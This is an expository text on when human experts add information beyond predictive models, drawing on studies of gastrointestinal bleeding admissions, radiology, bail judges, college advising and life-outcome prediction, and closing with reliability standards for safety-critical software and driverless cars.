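A better test for extra information is to compare patients who are identical in the recorded data. If doctors treat them differently, and the difference matches what happens later, the doctors must be using something outside the data. Let $\hat{Y}$ be the expert's prediction. An expert with no extra information satisfies

$$Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X$$

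which means that among cases with the same features, the expert's prediction carries no further information about the outcome. Alur and colleagues test this hypothesis as follows:

1. Match patients into pairs with identical features, or features as similar as possible.
2. Calculate the experts' total loss on these patients.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it comes up heads, swap the two predictions. Then calculate the loss again.
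4. Repeat the third step many times, and count how often the shuffled predictions do as well as the real ones.

If the experts have no information beyond the model's inputs, swapping their predictions between two patients with identical inputs should not tend to raise or lower the loss, so the real loss should look like one of the shuffled losses. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose loss is at least as low as the real one. A swap can change the number of errors only if the two patients differ in both prediction and outcome.

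The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients with bleeding in the gut who came to three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018. They counted a physician's decision to admit a patient as a prediction of an adverse outcome, which meant an urgent procedure in hospital to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or discharge followed by readmission within 30 days. The features were the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford score, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. Judged on accuracy alone, the score was at least as good as the physicians:

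| Who is admitted | Share of patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with an adverse outcome who were admitted | Patients without one who were sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The physicians admitted almost everybody, which is understandable because a wrong discharge can be fatal. Admitting patients with a score above 1 would have caught nearly as many adverse outcomes and filled fewer beds. Admitting only those above 7 would have produced the highest number of correct decisions, but it would have sent home more than a quarter of the patients who had an adverse outcome.

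Even so, the physicians passed the test easily. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, both the decisions and the outcomes differed in 44, and the physicians had admitted the right patient in 42 of those. If they had chosen at random, the chance of doing that well would be less than one in a billion. No model restricted to the same nine inputs can make these distinctions, because it has to give both patients in a pair the same prediction.

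But this result tells us more about whether the physicians had information than about how useful it was. The other 956 pairs couldn't count for or against them, and the p-value is tiny because the remaining 44 were so one-sided. The result also concerns only nine inputs, and some of what the physicians used may have been in the electronic record, where a larger model could find it.

A more serious problem is that the decision to admit a patient can affect the outcome. Suppose two patients have the same kind of bleed, which would stop without treatment. One is admitted by chance, and a specialist decides to operate, which counts as an adverse outcome. The other goes home and recovers. On this test, the physician would appear to have foresight. Alur and colleagues argue that missing outcomes are much less of a problem in their data because a separate specialist decides on the procedure and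 the hospitals record readmissions. They also acknowledge that their test doesn't allow for decisions that affect the outcome. Such decisions probably don't fully explain a result as one-sided as 42 out of 44, but they may explain some of it.

### Patients a model cannot tell apart

Exact matching is limited by how few patients share identical inputs. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 of the bleeding patients into 669 groups with identical inputs, most with only a handful of patients. The data were sufficient to show that physicians add something on average, but the groups were too small to show which patients benefit. Exact matching is impossible with X-rays because no two are identical.

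Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore group cases that a model can't usefully tell apart, even if their features differ. They start from a class $\mathcal{F}$ of models that someone could realistically use, for example all decision trees up to a certain size. A set of cases $S$ is $\alpha$-indistinguishable if, for every model $f$ in the class,

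$$\big|\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(X), Y \mid X \in S\big)\big| \le \alpha$$

The covariance measures whether higher predictions go with higher outcomes. When $\alpha$ is close to zero, no model in the class has a useful linear relation with the outcome inside the group, though the models can still be very useful for deciding which group a patient belongs to. With decision trees at most three levels deep as the class, more than 5,000 combinations of characteristics among the bleeding patients reduce to seven groups. Physicians' decisions still added predictive information that such trees could not provide.

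Now suppose that an entire population divides into groups of this kind. Within group $k$, fit a straight line that predicts $Y$ from the expert's prediction $\hat{Y}$, with intercept $\gamma_k$ and slope $\beta_k$. Both $Y$ and $\hat{Y}$ lie between 0 and 1. The main theorem states that for every model $f$ in the class,

$$E_k\big[(Y - \gamma_k - \beta_k \hat{Y})^2\big] + 4\,\mathrm{Cov}_k(Y, \hat{Y})^2 \;\le\; E_k\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big] + 2\alpha$$

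The corrected expert prediction has a lower squared error in the group than any model in the class, by at least four times the squared covariance between the expert's prediction and the outcome, minus a small allowance of $2\alpha$.

The proof has two steps. First, a model's squared error in the group is at least $\mathrm{Var}_k(Y) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_k(f(X), Y)$, so it can't be more than $2\alpha$ below the variance of $Y$. Second, the best linear function of the expert's predictions has a squared error that is $\mathrm{Cov}_k(Y,\hat{Y})^2 / \mathrm{Var}_k(\hat{Y})$ below that variance. The expert's predictions lie between 0 and 1, so their variance is at most one quarter and this reduction is at least $4\,\mathrm{Cov}_k(Y,\hat{Y})^2$.

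The guaranteed gain can be far smaller than the actual gain. For a nurse who always recognises the grey patients, the covariance between her marks and deterioration is $0.05 \times 0.70 = 0.035$. The theorem guarantees a reduction of 0.0049 in squared error, but the actual reduction, calculated earlier, is 0.0258. If the expert's predictions have no covariance with the outcome in a group, the fitted slope is zero and the expert's predictions don't affect the method's predictions for that group.

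### What the X-ray result shows

Alur, Raghavan and Shah tested the idea on atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of a lung. They used eight leading models from a public competition and 500 X-rays that the models had not trained on. They compared the models with three radiologists, using the majority vote of five other radiologists as the correct answer. Overall, the three radiologists and the models did about equally well.

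All eight models answered "atelectasis" on 148 of the 500 X-rays (29.6%), so their answers could not separate the sick patients in this group from the healthy ones. The radiologists could do so to some extent. One radiologist, for instance, correctly cleared 42.9% of the healthy patients and identified 84.0% of the sick ones. All three radiologists did better than every model on these X-rays by the researchers' measure, a correlation between yes/no answers and the truth.

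That measure is zero for anyone who gives the same answer every time, so the models had to score zero in this group. The percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition and 42 did not. Accepting the first radiologist's verdicts instead of the models' would avoid 18 false alarms but miss 17 real cases. The second radiologist's verdicts would avoid 20 false alarms but miss 29 cases, and the third's would avoid 8 but miss 7. If a missed case is worse than a false alarm, the hospital would be better off following the models.

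The radiologists' answers are more useful as evidence than as final diagnoses. About 79% of the patients whom the first radiologist called sick had the condition, compared with 49% of those the radiologist cleared. Using these two figures instead of a single estimate of 72% for the whole group would lower the average squared error by about 8%, at least on the same 148 patients. Human judgement therefore helped on nearly 30% of the patients in the sense that it added information missing from the models' answers, but this does not mean that the radiologists should decide those cases.

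### Extra information or a better rule?

The radiologists in this experiment saw only the X-ray, so whatever they added came from reading the same image differently. Their contribution could also reflect a reading habit they shared with the five colleagues who supplied the correct answers. A model that reads X-rays better might make their contribution redundant. Even the existing models may contain information that the test didn't use, since a yes/no answer omits how confident a model is.

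The matched pairs of bleeding patients were different because their inputs were identical, so no rule using those inputs could have separated them. An expert's success in telling them apart is evidence of extra information, though admission may also affect the outcome. The members of a group are indistinguishable only to a particular class of models, so an expert who can tell them apart may have extra information, a rule outside the class, or both. A hospital that wants to improve its model needs to find out which, because it would have to record new facts in the first case and try a better model in the second.

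Another experiment in the same paper lies between these two. People looked at photographs of groups who had just attempted an escape room, where players solve puzzles to get out, and guessed which groups had succeeded. Five standard algorithms were given the same task, using 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. The researchers then built a stronger predictor from many small decision trees, which was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best set of human participants. Yet among photographs that this predictor scored similarly, the human guesses still helped to identify which groups had succeeded. The people could see the whole photograph, so they may have noticed something that the 33 features omit. But small trees can't express every rule for using those features, so the human guesses may instead reflect information in the features that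 the trees missed.

### Experts who act on what they learn

College advisers meet students to help them, and when they succeed, they change the outcome. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, adapted the matched-pairs test to this situation. Georgia State University had taken part in a randomised trial of intensive advising, in which software flagged students at risk. Five advisers held 5,269 meetings with students in the treatment group and logged which of 20 types of intervention they used, such as correcting a schedule or suggesting that the student see an instructor.

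One student told an adviser about a medical condition that prevented walking long distances. The two worked out a timetable of suitable courses in nearby classrooms, and the student got good grades that semester. Schechtman and colleagues would call such an action "expertly targeted" if it improves the student's outcome, if the adviser chose it because of information that the algorithm lacks, and if it helps this student more than it would help a student without the medical condition.

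They prove that data on features, actions and outcomes alone can't establish all three. Suppose students whom advisers send to a tutor get better grades than similar students who aren't sent. Tutoring may help everybody, in which case the advisers' choice of students added nothing. Or the advisers may have picked students who seemed motivated and would have done well anyway. Both explanations can produce the same data. If the tutored students got worse grades, that would be just as ambiguous, because advisers may give most of their help to students with a family emergency that the software has no record of.

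The matched-pairs test therefore identifies only possible cases of expert action. Five types of intervention were statistically significantly associated with later grades or staying enrolled, after controlling for the recorded features. From this, Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two out of three interventions were plausibly targeted using information the algorithm did not have. This estimate should be treated as generous, because a type of intervention can pass the test even if not every instance of it was well chosen.

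The advisers' 1,888 written comments are the more convincing evidence. In them, advisers mention students' money problems, career plans and personal circumstances, so they clearly learned facts that were not in the administrative data, and they appear to have used them. Students in the trial's treatment group graduated more often, but it is still unclear how much those facts helped, because the students received the software, the planning and the advisers together.

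### Outcomes that thousands of features don't predict

Some facts missing from a model's inputs are unavailable to experts too. The best evidence comes from the Fragile Families Challenge, reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). The challenge used a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Interviewers had repeatedly questioned the parents, and later also the children and their teachers, so the data included much of what a social worker might ask about. The organisers gave researchers 12,942 features covering each child's life from birth to age nine and asked them to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted.

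The organisers released the outcomes for half of the 4,242 families and held back the rest for testing. They scored each set of predictions by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where the sums run over held-out families and $\bar{y}$ is the average outcome in the training data. Predicting that average for everyone scores zero, and perfect predictions score one. Of the 160 teams that submitted predictions, the best reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression with four features, chosen by a researcher who knew the field, did nearly as well. The teams' predictions also resembled each other more than they resembled the truth, and much the same families surprised all of them.

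The outcomes may still be predictable in principle. There were far more features than training families, so much of the error may be what Lundberg and colleagues call learning error, and a study with a million families might do better. But many different methods failed to improve much on predictions from four features, which shows that collecting thousands of features doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast.

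Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families and found that some important facts were missing because the survey never asked about them or its answers captured them poorly. Other influences came after the features had been recorded, when the children were between nine and fifteen. A social worker who knew a family well might have supplied some of the missing facts, although the Challenge did not test this, but nobody could have known about events that had yet to happen. Dawes and colleagues make the same point about parole, where the outcome may depend on which old friends a former prisoner happens to meet in the first days after release.

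Experts are therefore more likely to have useful extra information when they can already observe the cause of the outcome. A patient who will deteriorate within 24 hours may already look grey, but a nine-year-old may show no sign of what will lower their grades at fifteen.

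## Do experts do better when they overrule a model?

An expert who reverses a model's yes/no decision improves it only if the model was wrong. Suppose a model is right in 850 of 1,000 cases and an expert reverses 100 of its decisions. If the expert picks the 100 at random, about 15 reversals will correct a mistake and 85 will create one. If false positives and false negatives are equally harmful, the reversals improve the results only if the model was wrong in more than half of those 100 cases, which is over three times its usual error rate. An expert who is better than chance at spotting the model's mistakes can still fall short of that and make the results worse.

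### Experts against formulas since 1928

Most of the older evidence compares experts and formulas working separately. The earliest study in Meehl's 1954 book is by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who worked with the Illinois parole board in the 1920s. Burgess listed 21 factors, such as the type of offence and whether a prisoner had ever held a job, and counted how many were favourable for each prisoner. Two prison psychiatrists also made predictions. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that when the psychiatrists predicted that a man would keep to his parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 86% for the count. When they predicted a violation, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 51% for the count. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the count gave a prediction for everyone.

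William Grove and colleagues collected 136 studies comparing experts' predictions with a formula's in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000). The formula was substantially more accurate in 46% of them, the two were close in 48%, and the expert was substantially more accurate in about 6% (eight studies). Recht gives the cutoff for "substantially" as about five percentage points, but the meta-analysis gives it as nine or ten. A later meta-analysis by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) found similar results in 48 comparisons, with 52% favouring the formula and 10% the expert.

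In some of the 136 comparisons, the clinicians had more information than the formula. They still generally did not outperform it, and they did worse relative to it when their information included an interview. In 1996, Grove and Meehl wrote that the eight exceptions probably arose from a combination of chance and the clinicians' extra data.

This is strong evidence against replacing a good formula with unaided judgement. It's weaker evidence about overrides, because an expert who predicts worse than a formula overall might still know which few predictions to change.

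### Does scoring by averages favour rules?

Recht argues that Meehl's contest was rigged because both sides agreed to judge predictions by their average score. For people with the same recorded data, the prediction with the lowest average squared loss is the share of them who reoffend, and past cases give that share if the future resembles the past. Other scoring functions may lead to a different best prediction, but it still depends only on that share. Once people agree to score by averages, the scoring rule determines the best procedure, which is a statistical one. Recht calls this "metrical determinism".

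The argument applies only when everyone with the same recorded data must get the same prediction. An expert with extra information can give those people different predictions and lower the average loss. Suppose 30% of a group reoffend, so the formula predicts 0.3 for everyone and has a loss of 0.21. A parole officer predicts 0.1 for half the group and 0.5 for the other half. These predictions raise the loss to 0.25 if the officer is guessing, but lower it to 0.17 if the two halves really do reoffend at rates of 10% and 50%.

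Averages don't favour rules over experts who have information the rules lack. They do favour rules when both sides have the same data, as Meehl stipulated. Even then, Recht's argument shows only that the ideal prediction depends on a rate. Meehl's evidence was needed to show that a formula fitted to a few hundred cases will estimate that rate better than a clinician with 20 years of experience.

Recht's stronger argument is that contests between experts and models cover only questions with a short list of possible answers and data that a machine can read. A judge or family doctor may also weigh benefits that the label doesn't record, and a person affected by a decision cares more about that decision than about the average. Statistical rules also go out of date unless somebody maintains them. Experts still need to be checked, though. Recht quotes Meehl's reply to a clinician who feels that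 a case is different, which was to count how often the clinician is right when he feels that way.

### What judges see and the data omit

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied bail decisions for 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. The researchers trained a model made of many small decision trees to predict this risk from features such as the defendant's criminal record and current charge, then tested it on other defendants.

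The judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear in court. In a simulation that released defendants in order of predicted risk, failures to appear fell by about 25% with the same number of people in jail. Alternatively, the court could have jailed about 42% fewer people with no more failures to appear.

For their simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, because the data include outcomes only for defendants who were released. They used the outcomes of released defendants with similar records, which could badly understate the risk if judges jailed people because of something outside the data, such as a gang tattoo.

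One of the ways they dealt with the problem was contraction, described earlier, which doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. They started with the people released by the most lenient fifth of judges and simulated jailing more of them, beginning with those the model rated riskiest. The next most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants and had 9.9% fewer failures to appear. With the same number of extra jailings, the model would have reduced failures to appear by 20.1%.

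This comparison would make the model look better than it is if the most lenient judges were unusually good at noticing signs of risk missing from the data, such as tattoos. The people they released would then be safer than defendants with similar records whom stricter judges released. To check this, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model only on defendants the lenient judges released and used it to predict outcomes for those the stricter judges released. Its predictions were about right, so the lenient judges had no apparent special skill.

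They also tried a worst case for the full simulation, assuming that everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have failed to appear if released. The model kept 58% of its reduction in failures to appear, leaving a reduction of roughly 14%, and 44% of its reduction in jailing, leaving roughly 19%. These gains remain because most of the model's gains come from jailing high-risk people whom judges released, and those people's outcomes are known.

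Kleinberg and colleagues also tested whether the unrecorded facts helped the judges, by training a second model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. This "predicted judge" reproduces a typical judge's habits but has no access to tattoos, demeanour or anything else outside the data. If judges used those facts well, they should have beaten it. Compared with the second most lenient fifth of judges, the predicted judge would have reduced failures to appear by 13.4%, against the real judges' 9.9%. Models trained on a single judge's decisions also outperformed the real judges, so the result doesn't depend on pooling many opinions. On average, the judges' departures from their usual habits made their decisions worse.

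Judges may have been pursuing other goals, such as keeping a parent at home. Kleinberg and colleagues checked the goals they could measure. Releasing defendants by their predicted risk of failing to appear would also have reduced arrests for violent crime, and the model could meet limits on racial disparities with little loss in performance. They had no data on employment or family circumstances. The study also simulates a court that follows the model completely, so it doesn't show how judges use a model's advice.

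### Judges who overrule a recommendation

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The city gives them a risk score, based on points for age, criminal record and current charges, and a recommendation to release or detain. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

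A judge may overrule the algorithm because she ranks defendants differently or because she wants to release more or fewer people. To isolate the effect of ranking, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared misconduct among those people with the expected misconduct among the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Misconduct means missing a court date or getting arrested again before the case ends.

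The expected figure again includes people whom the judge detained, so the researchers had to estimate it:

1. Choose a risk score and take all defendants at or below it.
2. For each judge, calculate the share of these defendants released and the misconduct rate among them.
3. Fit a straight line to the 62 judges' results.
4. Read off the misconduct rate at a release rate of 100%, where no outcomes would be missing.

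Like contraction, this method relies on the court assigning cases more or less at random, which it does within each shift. The extrapolation is short because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, about 15% of the usual rate. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

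The comparison with random release is less damning than it sounds, because the algorithm itself did only slightly better than chance. Releasing everybody would have led to a misconduct rate of 14.7%. Releasing only the people the algorithm recommended releasing, just over 80% of the total, would have lowered this to 13.8%. A judge therefore had to be only about a percentage point worse than the algorithm to do worse than random release. Still, the misconduct rate among the people judges actually released was 15.9%, which is higher than if the court had released everyone.

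The 90% estimate also has a standard error of 6.1 points, so the share of judges who beat the algorithm could plausibly be anything from almost none to about a fifth. But the differences between judges were partly persistent. After a correction for statistical noise, judges' performance in the first half of the period had a correlation of 0.64 with their performance in the second half. The results also held for new arrests alone, for missed court dates alone and for a measure that weighted offences by their cost to society. Against a more sophisticated model, the estimated share of judges who did worse rose to 95%.

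### What distinguishes the better judges

Angelova and colleagues could not reliably identify the judges who make up the 10%. Instead, they compared judges who had more than a one-in-ten chance of doing at least as well as the algorithm, a somewhat wider group, with all the other judges. Compared with the algorithm, overrides by the first group lowered misconduct by 1.5 percentage points, while overrides by the other judges raised it by 3.5 points.

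The two groups of judges overruled the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar records. Experience, political party, gender, race and having a law degree did not predict which group a judge belonged to. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

The stronger and weaker judges differed in how they used facts the algorithm did not have. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, the researchers built models that predicted the judges' decisions from the recorded features. The predicted decisions for the two groups were almost equally good. The stronger judges' actual decisions were better than their predicted ones, which suggests that they used unrecorded facts well, while the weaker judges' actual decisions were worse than their predicted ones.

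Weaker judges were less likely to release people with no phone number or with an address in another state, though neither fact predicted misconduct very well. They were more likely to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, even though these did predict misconduct. They also reacted to irrelevant events. After a different defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, weaker judges' release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while stronger judges' rates hardly changed. In a survey, weaker judges gave more importance than stronger judges to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, drug use and money.

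Stronger judges were also 9.3 percentage points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions and 12.8 points more likely to order supervision, whereas weaker judges relied more on cash bail. Treatment or supervision may itself prevent misconduct, so some of the stronger judges' advantage could come from helping defendants rather than predicting their behaviour. The same ambiguity arose with the college advisers.

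These judges also had little context. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and rarely asked the defendant anything. A nurse who has watched a patient for an hour may have much better reasons to disagree with a model.

Fear of blame can also influence judges. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 50%. Albright argues that the recommendation protects judges from blame if a released defendant commits a violent crime. If so, some harsh overrides may reflect the risk to the judge's reputation more than information about the defendant.

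### Radiologists with and without clinical context

Researchers studying bail decisions have to infer what judges knew, but in an experiment they can control what information experts see. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients. Every radiologist saw the X-ray. Depending on the case, they also saw an AI system's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's reason for ordering the X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had. The AI was trained on about 250,000 labelled X-rays.

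Each radiologist worked under all four conditions, so differences in skill between radiologists could not explain the results. In one version, they assessed the same patients under all four, with at least two weeks between readings to make them less likely to remember the images. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the combined judgement of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

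The clinical history improved the radiologists' assessments. The AI predictions did not improve them on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists did take the AI into account, since their stated probabilities moved towards its predictions. The predictions improved assessments when the AI was very confident and worsened them when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure of their own reading and worsened the assessments of those who were confident.

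The experiment supports the usual argument for keeping experts involved, because the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked. It also shows that giving experts a second source of useful information can make some of their decisions worse. If they combined evidence correctly, having more of it would never make their decisions worse on average.

### Why people waste information they have

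Let $Y$ be 1 if the patient has the condition, $H$ the radiologist's own evidence and $A$ the AI's prediction. The rule for combining them is

$$\frac{P(Y=1 \mid H, A)}{P(Y=0 \mid H, A)} = \frac{P(Y=1 \mid H)}{P(Y=0 \mid H)} \times \frac{P(A \mid Y=1, H)}{P(A \mid Y=0, H)}$$

The radiologist starts with the odds based on their own evidence and multiplies them by a factor for the AI's prediction. That factor must count only the information the prediction adds to the radiologist's evidence.

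Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of their own evidence, although both came largely from the same image.

Suppose 20% of patients like this one have the condition, and a shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by four, which raises the probability to 50%. The AI flags the patient because of the same shadow, so its flag adds no new information and the probability is still 50%. A radiologist who treats the flag as independent evidence multiplies the odds by four again and arrives at 80%. A radiologist who makes the same mistake but gives the flag only half the weight that independent evidence would deserve multiplies the odds by two (the square root of four) and arrives at 67%, which is still too high.

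Now suppose the AI's evidence is independent, so the right answer is 80%. A radiologist who gives it half weight arrives at 67%, which is too low but closer than the 50% they started with. Giving the AI too little weight still improves the reading, though by less than it could, whereas double counting can make the reading worse than it would have been without the AI. Agarwal and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist working without AI or to the AI alone.

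Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong found in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* that people gave a model's prediction much the same weight whether or not they had information the model lacked. They therefore relied on the model too little in ordinary cases and too much when they had valuable information of their own.

An invented example shows what this costs. A shop manager and a model both forecast daily sales. On nine days out of ten, the model is typically off by 5 units and the manager by 10. On the tenth day there is a street festival that only the manager knows about, and the model is off by 30 while the manager is still off by 10. If their errors are independent, the average squared errors are:

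| Method | Ordinary days | Festival days | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 25 | 900 | 112.5 |
| Manager alone | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average of the two every day | 31 | 250 | 53 |
| Model on ordinary days, manager on festival days | 25 | 100 | 32.5 |

Averaging the two forecasts every day is much better than using either alone, but it makes forecasts for ordinary days worse and loses much of the benefit of knowing about the festival.

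*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) tested whether reminding people what a model leaves out improves their predictions. Prompts about unrecorded facts changed how people used the model's predictions but did not reliably make their own more accurate. People who know that a fact is missing from a model still have to judge how far to adjust its prediction.

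### When overrides help

Some of the best evidence in favour of overrides comes from child-welfare work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen calls about possible neglect or abuse see a risk score calculated from administrative records. For a time, a technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they had not been told of the fault. They could compare the score with what the caller said and with the family's records.

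This shows that the screeners could tell some faulty scores from correct ones. It doesn't establish that their decisions were better for the children, or that they could improve on a score that was working properly. But a model can't correct for a broken data feed by learning more from past cases, while a person with the file open has a good chance of noticing the problem.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on people and AI systems working together more generally. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Compared with the better one alone, they tended to do better when that was the person and worse when it was the AI. They also did worse on decision tasks and better on tasks that involved creating something.

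Requiring an expert and a model together to beat the better of the two alone is a demanding standard, since a hospital may not know in advance which is better. The average also covers many kinds of task, so it doesn't show what happens when the expert knows a decisive fact that the model lacks. But it is evidence against assuming that adding a person to a good model improves decisions.

Overrides are most likely to help when an input is plainly wrong, or when the case resembles Meehl's broken leg and the expert can point to a specific missing fact with a well-understood effect. It also matters how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If missing a deteriorating patient is far worse than a false alarm, a nurse's cautious override can be right even if the patient will probably be fine.

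A hospital can test this by asking nurses to write down their reason for each override before the outcome is known. The easiest overrides to check are those where a nurse sends home a patient the model flagged, provided someone follows up with the patient. Overrides where a nurse adds care are harder to check, because the care may prevent the deterioration that would have proved the nurse right. With 100 checked overrides made for the same reason, the hospital could estimate the model's error rate in those cases to within about ten percentage points. A single nurse might make only ten overrides a year, which would give a margin of about 30 points, so the hospital would learn which reasons to trust before it learned which nurses to trust.

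## How does this differ from the reliability expected of engineered systems?

Makers of aircraft controls and railway signals have to argue in advance that a dangerous failure is extremely unlikely. A hospital that relies on nurses to catch a learned model's mistakes, by contrast, finds out how often the model errs by using it on patients. Engineers have never been able to show by testing alone that software meets the strictest reliability targets, so they also rely on other kinds of evidence. Much less of that evidence is available for learned models, though critics often hold them to the same standard.

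### How a conventional system earns trust

Engineers designing a hypothetical chemical tank with an automatic relief valve start with a specification, a written statement of what the system must do for every permitted input. For example, if the pressure exceeds 10 bar, the valve must open within two seconds. They then list the ways each part can fail, such as a sensor that reads too low or a valve that sticks, and work out the consequences. They build the tank to withstand 20 bar, which leaves a margin for mistakes in their calculations. They fit three pressure sensors and open the valve when any two read above 10 bar, so one broken sensor can't disable the valve. Finally, they test every requirement and record which test covers each one.

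IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). At SIL 4, the strictest, a system in continuous operation must average less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. DO-178C, the standard for software in civil aircraft, requires developers to trace code to written requirements and requirements to tests. For the most critical software, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. Suppose a valve should open when the pressure is high and either the pump is running or an operator has pressed a button. Four well-chosen tests can show this for all three conditions.

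Civil aviation has the best-known numerical target, which is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight ($10^{-9}$ per hour). Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend this target as reasonable. At that rate, one critical system on a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini also mention that the target excludes software faults.

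### Why testing alone cannot reach such targets

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of $r$ per hour. The probability that it runs for $T$ hours without failing is $e^{-rT}$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below $r$, engineers need a failure-free test so long that a system with rate $r$ would have only a 5% chance of passing it:

$$e^{-rT} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad T = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

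Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours takes about three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,300 hours a year, would need about 900 years. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system that should fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Even with 10,000 copies on test at once, the expected wait for the first failure is 114 years. They also consider tests that run faster than real time, which could make the wait manageable for a system that receives few inputs, as a hospital model seems to. But they point out that somebody also has to determine whether each answer is right. This is often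 the slowest step for a learned model, even when a computer can run it on a decade of hospital visits in an afternoon.

Finding and fixing faults during testing helps less and less as the system improves. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, the estimated average time between failures grew about 3.7-fold while the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. Testers find the common faults first, and those that remain can be extremely rare. In some large software systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Conventional software therefore also has a long tail of rare faults.

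Littlewood and Strigini also argue that if a system has run for $t$ hours without failing, someone with no prior opinion should conclude only that it has a 50% chance of running for another $t$. Any stronger belief needs other evidence, such as the simplicity of the design or the record of earlier products. Even if a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, and there is no other evidence about it, the estimated probability that the next one succeeds is 11/12, which leaves an 8% chance that it misses its target.

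According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini quote a predecessor of DO-178C, whose committee examined methods for estimating the probability of remaining software errors, trusted none of them, and asked for good practice and thorough documentation instead of setting a numerical requirement. Littlewood and Strigini think this provides far less assurance than is needed.

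Engineers can also design systems that don't depend on such reliable software. Under guidelines for British nuclear plants in the early 1990s, designers could not assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A separate safety mechanism had to provide the rest of the required protection. By the same $3/r$ rule, 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would support a claimed failure rate of one in 10,000, and a laboratory can run that many.

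### What the driving record shows

Driverless cars rely on learned models to recognise other road users. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure rule to these cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. Driverless cars would have to drive $3/(1.09 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

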